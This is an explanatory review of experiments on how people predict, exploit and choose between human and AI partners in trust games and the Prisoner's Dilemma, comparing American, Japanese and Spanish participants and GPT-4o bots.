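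Unlike a questionnaire score, predicted cooperation is in the same units as actual cooperation, so subtracting one from the other shows whether a person expected too much or too little cooperation, and by how much. Questionnaires might still help explain why a person expects an AI to defect, because many scales include separate items about a system's performance, process and purpose. Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analysed these items separately.

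When teammates share a goal, there may be no cooperative move to predict, and some researchers studying this case are trying to fix the units problem directly. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which a person and a robot called Otto sort shapes on a conveyor belt for a joint score. Otto sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its shapes in time, depending on the round. The person can hand over any share of the work, and the game pauses after every 20 shapes so they can rate how much they trust Otto. The researchers plan to put trust, reliance and capability on scales with a true zero and compare them as ratios. However, a trust rating of 60 doesn't necessarily mean that the person expects Otto to sort 60% of its shapes. Asking how many of the next 20 shapes Otto will sort would remove the ambiguity.

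## Expecting an AI to cooperate and defecting against it

When people cooperate less with a machine than with a human, they may be predicting the machine's cooperation quite well and deciding to take advantage of it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe this as reciprocity with unequal obligations, in which people may count on a machine to cooperate while feeling less bound to cooperate in return. The more obvious explanation is distrust. If people hold back because they expect the machine to let them down, better predictions would solve the problem.

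Karpus and colleagues designed their 2021 study to distinguish distrust from what they call algorithm exploitation. They ran the first four experiments between February and May 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each American participant played one game, once, against either an anonymous human or an AI. In the summer of 2021, the group repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In 2025, Karpus and colleagues compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games. Because the AI copied the cooperation rate of human players in the same country and role, predictions about both kinds of partner can be checked against the same actual rate.

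### How good the predictions were

The table shows how often the partner cooperated and how many participants predicted that it would. The prediction error, in percentage points, is in brackets.

| Country, game and partner's role | Actual cooperation | Predicted from an AI | Predicted from a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 49% | 51% (+2) | 59% (+10) |
| **Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 41% | 45% (+4) | 48% (+7) |
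| **US, trust game, first player** | 74% | 83% (+9) | 79% (+5) |
| **Japan, trust game, first player** | 68% | 70% (+2) | 82% (+14) |
| **US, trust game, second player** | 75% | 55% (−20) | 56% (−19) |
| **US, Chicken** | 69% | 70% (+1) | 67% (−2) |
| **US, Stag Hunt** | 86% | 79% (−7) | 78% (−8) |

Because participants answered yes or no, a gap of a few points doesn't show that they misjudged the other player. Still, predictions about the AI were mostly at least as close to actual cooperation rates as predictions about people. Japanese participants were 14 points too optimistic about human first players but only two about the AI. American first-player predictions are the main exception, with a larger gap for the AI than for humans.

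The one large error about the AI came from American first players, who had to predict whether the second player would return their cooperation. Only 55% expected the AI to cooperate, but it did so 75% of the time. Karpus and colleagues' figures for Japan as a whole imply that roughly 55% of Japanese first players also expected the AI to cooperate, and it did so 66% of the time. But the Americans underestimated human second players just as much, so their error looks like general caution about being let down rather than a special distrust of machines.

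Of the 46 American first players who predicted that the AI would defect, 31 still cooperated by passing it the decision. Some may have been acting sensibly, since passing earns more on average when the AI's chance of cooperating exceeds 43%, and a person who puts that chance at 45% would still predict defection. But it seems unlikely that all 31 put it between 43% and 50%, so some were probably just willing to gamble.

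### What people did after predicting cooperation

Expectations of the two kinds of partner were similar, but Americans treated them differently when there was something to gain by defecting:

| Participant's cooperation | With an AI | With a human |
|---|---|---|
| **US, second player in the trust game** | 34% | 75% |
| **Japan, second player in the trust game** | 56% | 66% |
| **US, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 36% | 49% |
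| **Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 42% | 41% |
| **US, first player in the trust game** | 78% | 74% |
| **Japan, first player in the trust game** | 79% | 68% |

The American second players give the clearest evidence of exploitation. When they chose, they already knew that their partner had cooperated, so distrust could not have been a reason to defect. Defecting earned them an extra 60 cents, more than the 50 cents they received for taking part. Two thirds defected when the partner was an AI, compared with a quarter when the partner was human.

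Participants' earlier predictions made little difference. Among Americans who had predicted that the first player would cooperate, 35% returned the AI's cooperation and 80% returned a human's. Of the fourteen people who had expected the AI to defect and then saw it cooperate, only four cooperated in return. The AI's unexpected cooperation does not seem to have made people more generous towards it, although the group is very small.

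In the Prisoner's Dilemma nobody knew the partner's move, so a person who defected might have been protecting themselves. The published counts make it possible to sort the American participants by what they expected and what they did:

| Prediction and choice | AI partner (101 people) | Human partner (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected cooperation and cooperated** | 28 | 42 |
| **Expected cooperation and defected** | 24 | 17 |
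| **Expected defection and cooperated** | 8 | 7 |
| **Expected defection and defected** | 41 | 34 |

About one in six people who expected defection cooperated, whether their partner was an AI or a human. Among those who expected cooperation, 54% cooperated with the AI and 71% with a human. Slightly fewer people expected cooperation from the AI, but this explains little of the 13-point gap in overall cooperation rates. If the AI group had been as optimistic as the human group and had otherwise behaved the same, its cooperation rate would have risen from about 36% to about 38%, closing only about three points of the gap.

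The statistical evidence is much weaker here than in the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and got a p-value of 0.028 for the gap in cooperation. With a two-sided test, the p-value would be just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between how American second players treated AIs and how they treated humans is far too large for the choice of test to matter.

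### Ruling out distrust and competitiveness

Karpus and colleagues used two more games to narrow down the motive. One was Chicken, which resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma except that mutual defection is the worst outcome. If both players cooperate, they get 70 points each. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both defect, neither gets anything. A selfish player should therefore defect if the partner is going to cooperate, and cooperate if the partner is going to defect.

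Distrust would therefore make people cooperate *more* in Chicken. But 56% of participants cooperated with the AI and 69% with a human, though they expected about as much cooperation from one as from the other. Among those who expected cooperation, 57% cooperated with the AI and 73% with a human. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference only narrowly passes the one-sided test, but a difference in this direction is hard to explain by distrust.

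People might also have defected because they wanted to beat a machine, even if that meant giving up points. The Stag Hunt tests this, because a player who defects against a cooperating partner beats the partner but gives up 50 points. Only seven of the 79 people who expected the AI to cooperate defected, so few people were willing to give up points to beat it. Slightly fewer defected against humans they expected to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small difference to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

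People may cooperate with an AI for different reasons than with a person, even when the rates are similar. Karpus and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices in their own words. Those who had cooperated with an AI more often gave selfish reasons, while those who had cooperated with a human more often mentioned mutual benefit. This fits the pattern across the games, in which Americans were about as willing to cooperate with an AI as with a human when it served their own interests, as it does for a first player who expects the other player to reciprocate.

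### A pure act of kindness

A first player in the trust game can pass the decision on for selfish reasons, hoping to get 70 points instead of 30. Perhaps people felt no duty to reward the AI's move because they saw it as a calculated bet. To remove this excuse, Karpus and colleagues devised a game called Reciprocity, which 326 people played for stars worth 50 cents each.

The first player decides whether to stop or continue. If they continue, the second player faces the same choice. If the second player also continues, the first player either takes four stars and leaves the second player none, or gives each player two. The second player cannot earn more by continuing than by stopping, so continuing is an act of kindness.

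Participants facing an AI were always the first player. At the start, 91% of them continued, compared with 86% of those facing a human. But at the final decision, after the partner had been kind, only 22% shared the stars equally with an AI, compared with 43% with a human.

Karpus and colleagues treat the decision to continue at the start as a sign that the participant expected kindness, and they didn't ask for a separate prediction. This inference is weak, because many first players in the trust game passed the decision to an AI that they predicted would defect. Interpreting the final choices doesn't require this inference, because by then people knew that the AI had been kind, and most of them took everything.

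The original trust game result also held when the experimenters changed how they described the AI. In four further experiments in 2020, 422 people played the trust game and 214 played Chicken. For half of them, the AI's earnings went to an institution that it represented. The other half read a shorter introduction, which omitted the claim that the AI had been developed to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are. Participants in the trust game still exploited the AI under both descriptions. Those who played Chicken cooperated more than participants had in 2019, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group preregistered these replications and Reciprocity, but not the first four experiments.

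### Why the Japanese results differ

Japanese second players returned cooperation to 56% of AIs and 66% of humans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they treated the two almost identically. Japanese participants expected slightly less cooperation from AIs than American participants did, and were less confident when they did expect it, so optimism about machines does not explain their behavior.

The evidence from Karpus and colleagues is too weak to support the claim in their abstract that exploitation of AIs is "absent in Japan". The ten-point gap among Japanese second players goes in the same direction as the American one, and the study was too small to distinguish such a gap from chance. When they combined the two games, they calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw, if it was real. Japanese people may well exploit AIs a little more than they exploit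 humans.

The claim that people in Japan exploit AI less than Americans do is better supported, at least in the trust game. The odds of an American second player cooperating with an AI were 0.17 times the odds of cooperating with a human. In Japan the ratio was 0.65, nearly four times as high, and the difference between the countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, religiosity and experience with economics. Among people who expected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding ratio between the countries was 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 5.9, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

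The American and Japanese players also differed in more than nationality. The Americans played in 2019 and the Japanese in 2021, during the pandemic, on a different online marketplace. Timing alone is unlikely to explain the difference in the trust game, since Americans were still exploiting AIs in it in 2020. The translation might matter more. The English instructions described an AI being developed to be "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions". The Japanese version used the verb *ki ni suru*, which can mean to mind or worry about something, so it may have suggested more strongly than the English that the AI had feelings. Karpus and colleagues checked key passages by translating them back into English with Google Translate, which might easily miss such a difference.

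After each game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a human. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, and their feelings about exploiting AIs and humans did not differ significantly. Both groups were happy to have exploited the AI, with average ratings of 5.7 for the Americans and 5.1 for the Japanese.

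Karpus and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the greater guilt in Japan. They cite a study in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, and more willing to accept robots as targets of moral judgement. Japanese participants may also have worried more about their reputation, or have been quicker to imagine a person who would lose money if the AI did badly. Karpus and colleagues don't test any of these explanations, and they use "culture" to mean only the country where participants live.

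### Exploitation behind similar cooperation rates

People can exploit AIs more than they exploit humans, yet cooperate with them about as often. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of ten partners. The experimenters labelled each partner as a human or a bot, and labelled eight of the ten as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Every partner was actually a program that chose at random.

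Participants cooperated with 47.8% of AIs and 50.7% of humans, a difference that could be due to chance. In 41.1% of defections against AIs, participants had expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 29.9% of defections against humans. This kind of exploitation made up about 21% of all choices with AIs and 15% with humans. Overall cooperation rates were still close because defection by participants who expected defection was somewhat rarer with AIs.

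Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels may have raised cooperation by making the AIs seem more human, but they did not compare gendered bots with otherwise identical genderless ones. The labels did affect expectations. When their figures for human and AI partners are combined, participants predicted cooperation from about 73% of partners labelled female and about 40% of those labelled male, although both cooperated half the time. Participants also exploited the partners they thought most cooperative. Nearly half of the defections against female-labelled partners were exploitation, compared with 18% for male-labelled ones, and exploitation was most common against female-labelled AIs.

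Mutzner and colleagues found that playing alongside a supposed AI did not make people more exploitative afterwards. Their participants played a single Prisoner's Dilemma after ten rounds of the public goods game, and between 10% and 20% exploited their partner, whether the fourth member of their group had been a supposed human or a supposed AI. This does not contradict the evidence that an AI label affects exploitation, because participants were never told they were facing an AI. The experimenters introduced the partner only as another member of the previous group, and even in groups with an AI, the other two possible partners were human.

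### Repeated games

In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) studied repeated games, in which a person who exploits an AI has to face it again. In this laboratory experiment from a Spanish university, people played the Prisoner's Dilemma either with other humans or with an artificial agent. The agent acted as a human would and played on behalf of a human.

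In the experiment's one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. They were less likely to cooperate with the agent than with a human in repeated games with a limited number of rounds.

The experimenters also recorded what participants believed about their partners, so they could identify people who expected cooperation and defected anyway. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to exploit artificial agents than humans when they expect cooperation. Distrust cannot explain defection by people who expected the agent to cooperate, although it may have contributed to other defections.

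The Spanish and American results differ for one-shot games. Karpus and colleagues found that cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma was 13 percentage points lower with the AI, while the Spanish experiment showed no difference. Chance could explain some of this gap, since the American result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. The experiments also differed in who benefited from the agent's earnings and in whether people played online or in a laboratory.

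### No guilt, no retaliation, no human who loses

One explanation for exploitation is that people feel less guilty about letting a machine down. The American guilt ratings and the difference between the United States and Japan both fit this explanation. In Reciprocity, the clearest emotional difference was that participants who had exploited an AI felt less guilty than those who had exploited a human.

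These ratings probably understate the difference in guilt because Karpus and colleagues compared only people who had exploited their partner. If guilt deters people from exploiting humans, those who do it anyway will tend to feel the least guilt. Even so, Americans who exploited humans reported more guilt than those who exploited AIs. However, participants rated their feelings after learning the outcome, so some may have felt little guilt because they had already justified their choice. Their low guilt would then be a result of the exploitation, not a cause. The difference between the countries in how much the type of partner affected guilt also became statistically uncertain once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

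The Spanish results are harder to explain by a lack of guilt. If people don't mind exploiting artificial agents, they should do it in both one-shot and repeated games.

Fear of retaliation fits the Spanish pattern better. In a repeated game, a human may respond to defection by defecting in the next round, and participants may have thought an artificial agent less likely to retaliate. This would explain a gap that appears only when more rounds will follow. The last round would be a useful check because no partner can retaliate after it. If people cooperate less with the agent only because they don't fear retaliation from it, the gap should disappear in that round.

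Fear of retaliation cannot directly explain what the Americans did in one-shot games, because an anonymous human could not punish them either. Karpus and colleagues suggest that habits from everyday life may carry over. For example, drivers give way partly to avoid angry looks, which a self-driving car can't give. But Mutzner and colleagues report that in group games run by Makovi and co-workers, punishment raised cooperation with machines without eliminating the machine penalty, which disappeared only when players could also reward one another.

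Perhaps people exploit machines because no human loses by it. This must explain some of the behavior seen in experiments, since von Schenk and colleagues found that people gave more to machines whose earnings went to a person. Taking 100 points instead of 70 from a program that has no use for money harms nobody and is hard to call unfair.

Yet exploitation doesn't depend only on whether a human would lose out. The Spanish agent played on behalf of a human, but participants were still more likely to exploit it than a human partner. Americans exploited an AI whose earnings went to an institution, although Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that an institution differs from a particular person. In Japan, most second players cooperated with the AI even though its points benefited nobody and the instructions did not suggest otherwise.

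The three explanations could work together. Participants in the Spanish experiment may have felt some obligation to the human behind the agent, which would explain why they treated it like a person in one-shot games. They may have cooperated less in repeated games because they did not expect it to punish them. An experiment could test this by separately varying who receives the agent's money and whether the agent retaliates, but none of these studies varied both.

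Karpus and colleagues also propose that people defect against an AI because they interpret its cooperation differently from a human's. When a human cooperates, the partner can imagine them weighing their own interest against the common one and giving something up, but a machine may seem only to be carrying out its program. People who see its cooperation this way could predict it perfectly and still feel they have no sacrifice to repay, so better information about how reliably the AI cooperates would not change their minds.

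### How exploitation could change what people should expect

The AI in these experiments copied how humans treat other humans, which made it too generous. An AI first player facing Americans would earn about 24 points on average by passing the decision on, since only 34% of them return its cooperation and it earns 70 points when they do. It would earn 30 by ending the game at once. With Japanese second players, it would earn about 39 on average by passing. A program designed to maximise its own points should therefore cooperate with Japanese players but not with Americans.

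Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their dealings with humans may become less cooperative. If an AI second player learned to return cooperation as rarely as Americans return it to AIs, a human first player who still expected the old rate of 75% would pass the decision on and lose by it. The once well-calibrated prediction would have become a serious overestimate. Both sides would then do better by ending the game immediately, with each getting 30 points instead of a possible 70.

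Designers of automated cars might face this problem. If other drivers know that such a car will always give way, they can push in front of it. Karpus and colleagues suggest that self-driving taxis might for this reason catch on in Tokyo before New York, though they note that nobody knows whether behaviour in these games carries over to traffic. The games may exaggerate the problem, because an automated car usually has a passenger whose time other drivers would be wasting, or understate it, because drivers meet such cars repeatedly and can learn how far they will yield.

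### Neither agent was a language model

Karpus and colleagues' AI chose at random, with probabilities based on human choices. It could not explain itself, make a promise or complain, and participants knew about it only from a few sentences of instructions. The Spanish agent was not a language model either. The American and Japanese participants played before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had talked with a capable AI.

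People may feel more obliged to a partner that has talked with them. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), participants could chat with GPT-5.2 during repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and cooperation was high and at first comparable to that between humans. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that agents powered by language models could overcome the machine penalty in games with communication. Since the agents in both experiments could talk, people might still treat a silent language model like the programs that Americans exploited.

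## Choosing between human and AI partners

Karpus and colleagues assigned each participant a partner, but in everyday life people can often choose one, for instance when deciding whether to hire a translator or use a chatbot. A person who underestimates an AI may then pass over the better partner. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, studied such choices in two online experiments with 675 people. When the AI partners were unlabelled, participants underestimated by more than a quarter how much the AIs would give. The team's longer paper, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), adds a third experiment, for a total of 975 participants.

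### A trust game with two candidates

In this trust game, two candidates compete to be the second player. In each round, a player called the selector starts with 10 points and sends both candidates the same question, often about how many points they would return. All three players can read the replies. The selector then either gives all 10 points to one candidate or keeps them. The experimenters triple any points invested, so the chosen candidate has 30 points to divide, while the other candidate gets nothing. The selector gains from investing if the chosen candidate returns more than 10 points.

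Both candidates decide how much they would return before they learn whether the selector has chosen them. Selectors make their choice, predict what each candidate would return, and then see both decisions, including that of the candidate they turned down. This avoids the one-sided feedback that kept some of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants cynical.

Participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Jiang and colleagues gave each bot a personality and the rules of the game but no advice on how to play. The players were anonymous and the trios changed every round, so selectors could learn what candidates in their group were generally like but could not track individuals.

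### Hidden bots

In the first experiment, participants did not know that their group might contain bots. In the second, the experimenters warned everyone that some candidates could be bots, but in half of the groups they did not reveal which ones. Average returns and predictions in the groups without labels were as follows, in points out of 30:

| Group and type of candidate | Actual return | Predicted return | Prediction error |
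|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, all-human groups: humans** | 12.3 | 12.8 | +0.5 |
| **Experiment 1, mixed groups: humans** | 11.4 | 12.8 | +1.4 |
| **Experiment 1, mixed groups: bots** | 19.1 | 13.7 | −5.4 |
| **Experiment 2, mixed groups: humans** | 11.0 | 12.7 | +1.7 |
| **Experiment 2, mixed groups: bots** | 18.9 | 14.3 | −4.6 |

The human candidates in the mixed groups of the first experiment returned 38% of what they received, which is fairly typical. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, cite an average of 37% from a review of trust games between people. The bots returned 64%.

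Selectors predicted returns well in all-human groups but poorly in mixed groups, mainly because their trust barely changed with the candidate's trustworthiness (poor resolution). In the first experiment, the bots returned 7.7 points more than the humans, but selectors expected a difference of only 0.9.

Poor resolution explains only part of the error. Half of the candidates were bots, so a selector who knew the group's average return but could not tell the candidates apart would have expected about 15.2 points from everyone. That selector would have overestimated humans by 3.9 points and underestimated bots by the same amount. Selectors expected about 13.2 points on average, two points below the true average. They may have started with expectations suited to humans and not had enough rounds to adjust them.

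Selectors' predictions about humans got worse with experience. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance. By the last round, they expected 13.7 and humans returned 9.7, an overestimate of 4.0 points. Humans becoming less generous contributed more to this change than selectors becoming more optimistic. But selectors in all-human groups kept their predictions in line with what candidates returned, so the bots' high returns probably kept selectors from noticing the humans' decline.

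### Why selectors did not choose the bots

Selectors could have used reply length to identify the bots. Bots' replies averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for humans, even though the experimenters had told the bots to write no more than one sentence. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered at least one. In the second half of the game, real selectors picked a bot in 63% of those rounds. Choosing at random would have given about 64%, because some rounds offered two bots.

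Over the whole game, selectors in the first experiment invested in humans in 45% of rounds and in bots in 41%, and kept their points in the rest. They made the most profitable choice available in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% for selectors in all-human groups. They still earned more than those selectors because the bots they happened to choose returned so much.

Human candidates could return less than bots without losing investments to them, because selectors did not connect the higher returns with bots. A human kept almost 19 points on average from an investment and a bot kept 11, yet selectors chose the two about equally often.

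Jiang and colleagues also checked whether selectors avoided bots for reasons other than expected returns. Selectors favoured the candidate they expected higher returns from, and once the researchers controlled for this, whether a candidate was a bot had no detectable effect on the choice. This is weak evidence against prejudice, because people can hardly discriminate against bots they haven't identified.

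### How the bots' generosity raised expectations of humans

To explain the errors, Jiang and colleagues extended the delta rule for learning from surprises. In their version, a selector has one belief about humans, $B_h$, and another about bots, $B_b$, and a surprise from either kind of candidate can change both. After a selector invests in a bot that returns $R$ points, the beliefs become

$$B_b + \alpha_{bb}(R - B_b) \quad\text{and}\quad B_h + \alpha_{bh}(R - B_b)$$

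After an investment in a bot, the learning rate $\alpha_{bb}$ sets how much the surprise changes the selector's expectations of bots, and $\alpha_{bh}$ sets how much it changes the selector's expectations of humans. Two matching equations apply after an investment in a human.

Suppose a selector expects 12 points from everybody and invests in a bot that returns 19. With learning rates of 0.2 for bots and 0.1 for humans, the selector then expects 13.4 points from bots and 12.7 from humans. In the next round, the selector invests in a human who returns 10. If the selector lowers both expectations with a learning rate of 0.2 after this disappointment, they end up at 12.9 for bots and 12.2 for humans, less than one point apart even though the two returns differed by nine.

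The estimated learning rates fit this pattern. In groups without labels, selectors expected less of bots after humans disappointed them and more of humans after bots were generous. A simpler model with a single belief about all candidates predicted selectors' answers about as well, which suggests that they had not formed separate beliefs about humans and bots. Both models assume that selectors learned only from the candidate they invested in, although they also saw what the other candidate would have returned.

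The researchers call this misattribution, because selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity and blamed bots for the humans' selfishness. The term may suggest more deliberate reasoning than took place. After the first experiment, 83% of participants in mixed groups thought that at least one player had been a bot, but so did 55% of those in all-human groups. Many selectors may never have sorted the candidates into humans and bots, let alone consciously credited one group with the other's behaviour.

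The same process could occur without AI. Jiang and colleagues point out that human groups also contain subgroups that differ in both generosity and writing style, and an outsider could easily mistake one subgroup for another.

### What changed when selectors could see who was a bot

In the other half of the second experiment's groups, an icon showed whether each candidate was a human or a bot. Selectors who invested chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds and 42% of the time in the last five. Over the game, selectors who saw icons lost an average of 2.7 points per round compared with the best choice available to them, while selectors without icons lost 3.9.

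Predictions about bots improved too. By the final round, selectors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans, underestimating the bots by only 1.8 points. The icons let selectors track bots' and humans' returns separately, though they gave no information about how generous bots were. The general warning that some candidates might be bots did not have the same effect as the icons, since errors without icons were nearly as large as in the first experiment.

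It is less clear whether the icons improved predictions about humans. Jiang and colleagues first reported that disclosure did not significantly reduce the overestimation of humans. In their longer paper, they added that selectors who saw the icons did not overestimate humans by a statistically significant amount. Both results can hold because, with only 15 groups in each condition, the error with icons could be statistically indistinguishable from both zero and the error without icons. In the third experiment, which lasted 18 rounds instead of 10, icons reduced both errors. The original result may therefore be due more to the short game than to a lasting limit on what disclosure can do.

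### Why people chose humans at first

Low expectations of bots do not explain the early preference for humans. In the first two rounds with icons, selectors in the study by Jiang and colleagues expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the wrong direction to explain why they chose humans more often. The result is harder to dismiss because selectors made their predictions after choosing, and anyone trying to justify picking a human should have predicted more points from humans.

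Some selectors may have wanted a person to receive the money, as participants did in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues. When a selector invested in a human, another participant kept about 18 points. Selectors may also have liked the human candidates more. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) reports that people's preferences among artificial partners depended on how warm and competent the partners seemed, as well as on their scores.

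In other experiments, people did expect less from an AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), participants played several economic games and believed less in the other player's kindness when they dealt with an AI, by 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier version, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 62% of participants trusted an AI in the trust game, compared with 73% who trusted a human. They also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans.

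Together these results suggest that the immediate effect of disclosure does not reliably predict its later effects. If Jiang and colleagues had stopped after two rounds, they would have found only that labels discouraged people from choosing bots. But this reluctance does not always fade in a longer game. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people did not overcome their initial bias against a partner they knew was a machine.

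Experience can also change people's choice of partner when no money is involved. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. In the short experiments, they made this choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

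### What happened over 18 rounds

In the third experiment by Jiang and colleagues, selectors with icons again favoured humans at first and later preferred bots. Selectors without icons also came to choose bots more often than humans. In the second half, they invested in bots in 50% of rounds and in humans in 41%. People can learn something about hidden bots if they have enough time, perhaps from how candidates write.

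When humans disappointed them, however, selectors with icons moved their investments to bots, while those without icons tended to keep their points. Selectors with larger prediction errors kept their points more often, which suggests that people who cannot work out whom to trust may give up on trusting anyone and so miss the gains from investing in bots.

Human candidates did little to compete with the bots. In the second experiment, candidates whom selectors could identify as human returned less of each investment as the game went on, which made up for receiving fewer investments. Over 18 rounds, keeping more was no longer enough to make up for the lost investments, and their earnings fell in the second half.

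Jiang and colleagues explain this as a social dilemma among the human candidates. Selectors could not recognise individuals, so a human who returned more improved the reputation of all humans but bore the cost alone. Selectors chose humans more often in groups where humans returned more, with a correlation of 0.62. A rating for each candidate might have changed the humans' behaviour, because generous individuals could then have won investments for themselves.

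### How far the results extend beyond GPT-4o

Every bot in these experiments ran on GPT-4o. To see whether its generosity was unusual, Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other language models. All five wrote longer replies than humans did, and all except a small model from Mistral returned more points. The result was therefore not unique to GPT-4o, at least among the models available at the time.

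Newer models may be less generous. Yan and colleagues showed 20 models a few earlier exchanges from a trust game and asked what share the second player would return next. They fed each answer into the next set of examples until the answers reflected the model's own assumptions more than the original examples. The final averages for GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were below the human figure of 37%. This is only indirect evidence about how they would play, since a model could expect little from others and still return a lot. Li and Shirado (2025) tested cooperation more directly in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* and found that groups of language models cooperated less when more of them were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

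If bots were less generous than humans, the errors should reverse. Suppose bots returned 8 points and humans 12, and selectors without labels expected 10 from both. They would overestimate the bots and, because of the bots' low returns, underestimate the humans. Labels would then help generous humans, whereas in these experiments they helped generous bots.

The bots also couldn't learn. Jiang and colleagues gave them no information about other rounds or competing candidates' replies, so they kept returning about 19 points whether or not this won them investments. A bot that adjusted its returns to earn more might have cut them when its identity was hidden, because generosity then brought it few extra investments. With labels, it would eventually have had more reason to stay generous. The experiments did not test how well selectors could predict returns that changed in this way.

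Selectors formed expectations about populations, not about particular partners. Someone who works with the same AI assistant every day can learn how it behaves directly, without inferring this from other AIs. The results apply better to people who deal with many strangers, some of whom may be bots, as on a large online marketplace.

### Effects on later cooperation with people

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested whether experience with a bot changes how people later treat humans. Across two experiments, 4,171 people in the United States played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or another participant. The partner was actually a simple program that either always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat (cooperating in the first round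 and then copying the other player's previous move). Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who really was another participant.

The first partner's behaviour affected how people played the second game. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating at the start of the second game were 3.1 times as high for people who had faced tit for tat as for people who had faced a random partner. In the second experiment they were 1.9 times as high, and the difference disappeared about halfway through the game. People whose first partner had always defected started the second game normally but soon cooperated less. These effects were about equally strong whether people believed the first partner was a bot or a human.

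People who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the next human than people who had played with a supposed human, whichever strategy the bot had used. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, these ratios imply a fall to about 42% and 53%, respectively.

The smaller estimate is more credible. In the first experiment, people who had played with a bot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was real. Harrell and Traeger also paired people who had just come from the same experience, so two participants disappointed by their first partners could make each other's behaviour worse. In the second experiment, they paired people regardless of whom they had played with before. The difference in suspicion disappeared, but some of the fall in cooperation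 remained.

People cooperate less after playing with a bot than with a supposed human, but a cooperative bot can more than make up for this loss. The effects of the partner's strategy and supposed identity were largely independent, so their odds ratios can be multiplied. At the start of the second game, the odds of cooperating were about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high for people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot as for those who had played with a supposed human choosing at random. Playing with a supposed human who used tit for tat still led to more cooperation than playing with a bot that did the same.

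Reduced empathy may explain part of the bot effect. Before the first game of the second experiment, participants reported less compassion for a bot than for a human, and less effort to see things from its point of view. Controlling for these ratings moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, shrinking the effect by roughly a third. But the researchers did not ask participants to predict what the new partner would do, so participants may have cared less about the new partner, expected less cooperation, or both. Harrell and Traeger suggest that a human might seem riskier after a predictable bot, which would be a change in expectations rather than empathy.

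Playing with a supposed AI does not seem to have the same effect in groups, judging by the Prisoner's Dilemma that Mutzner and colleagues ran after their public goods game. Participants whose groups had contributed more were more likely to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the group's behaviour may have carried over even though the AI label did not. The other humans in each group may have kept participants thinking of the game as one between people.

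Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024), in *AI-induced indifference*, found that people blamed an AI less than a human for the same unfair behaviour. After an AI treated them unfairly, they were also less willing to punish an unfair person, even in a different context. People who excuse an AI may therefore tolerate selfish behaviour from humans too, although punishing unfairness can help sustain cooperation.

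Harrell and Traeger's bots could not talk and appeared on screen only as a picture of a robot. The researchers expect that an AI able to communicate might have different effects. If talking to an AI makes people feel more empathy for it, cooperation may fall less, and a smaller drop may carry over to the next person.

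## Predicting what AI players give to a common pool

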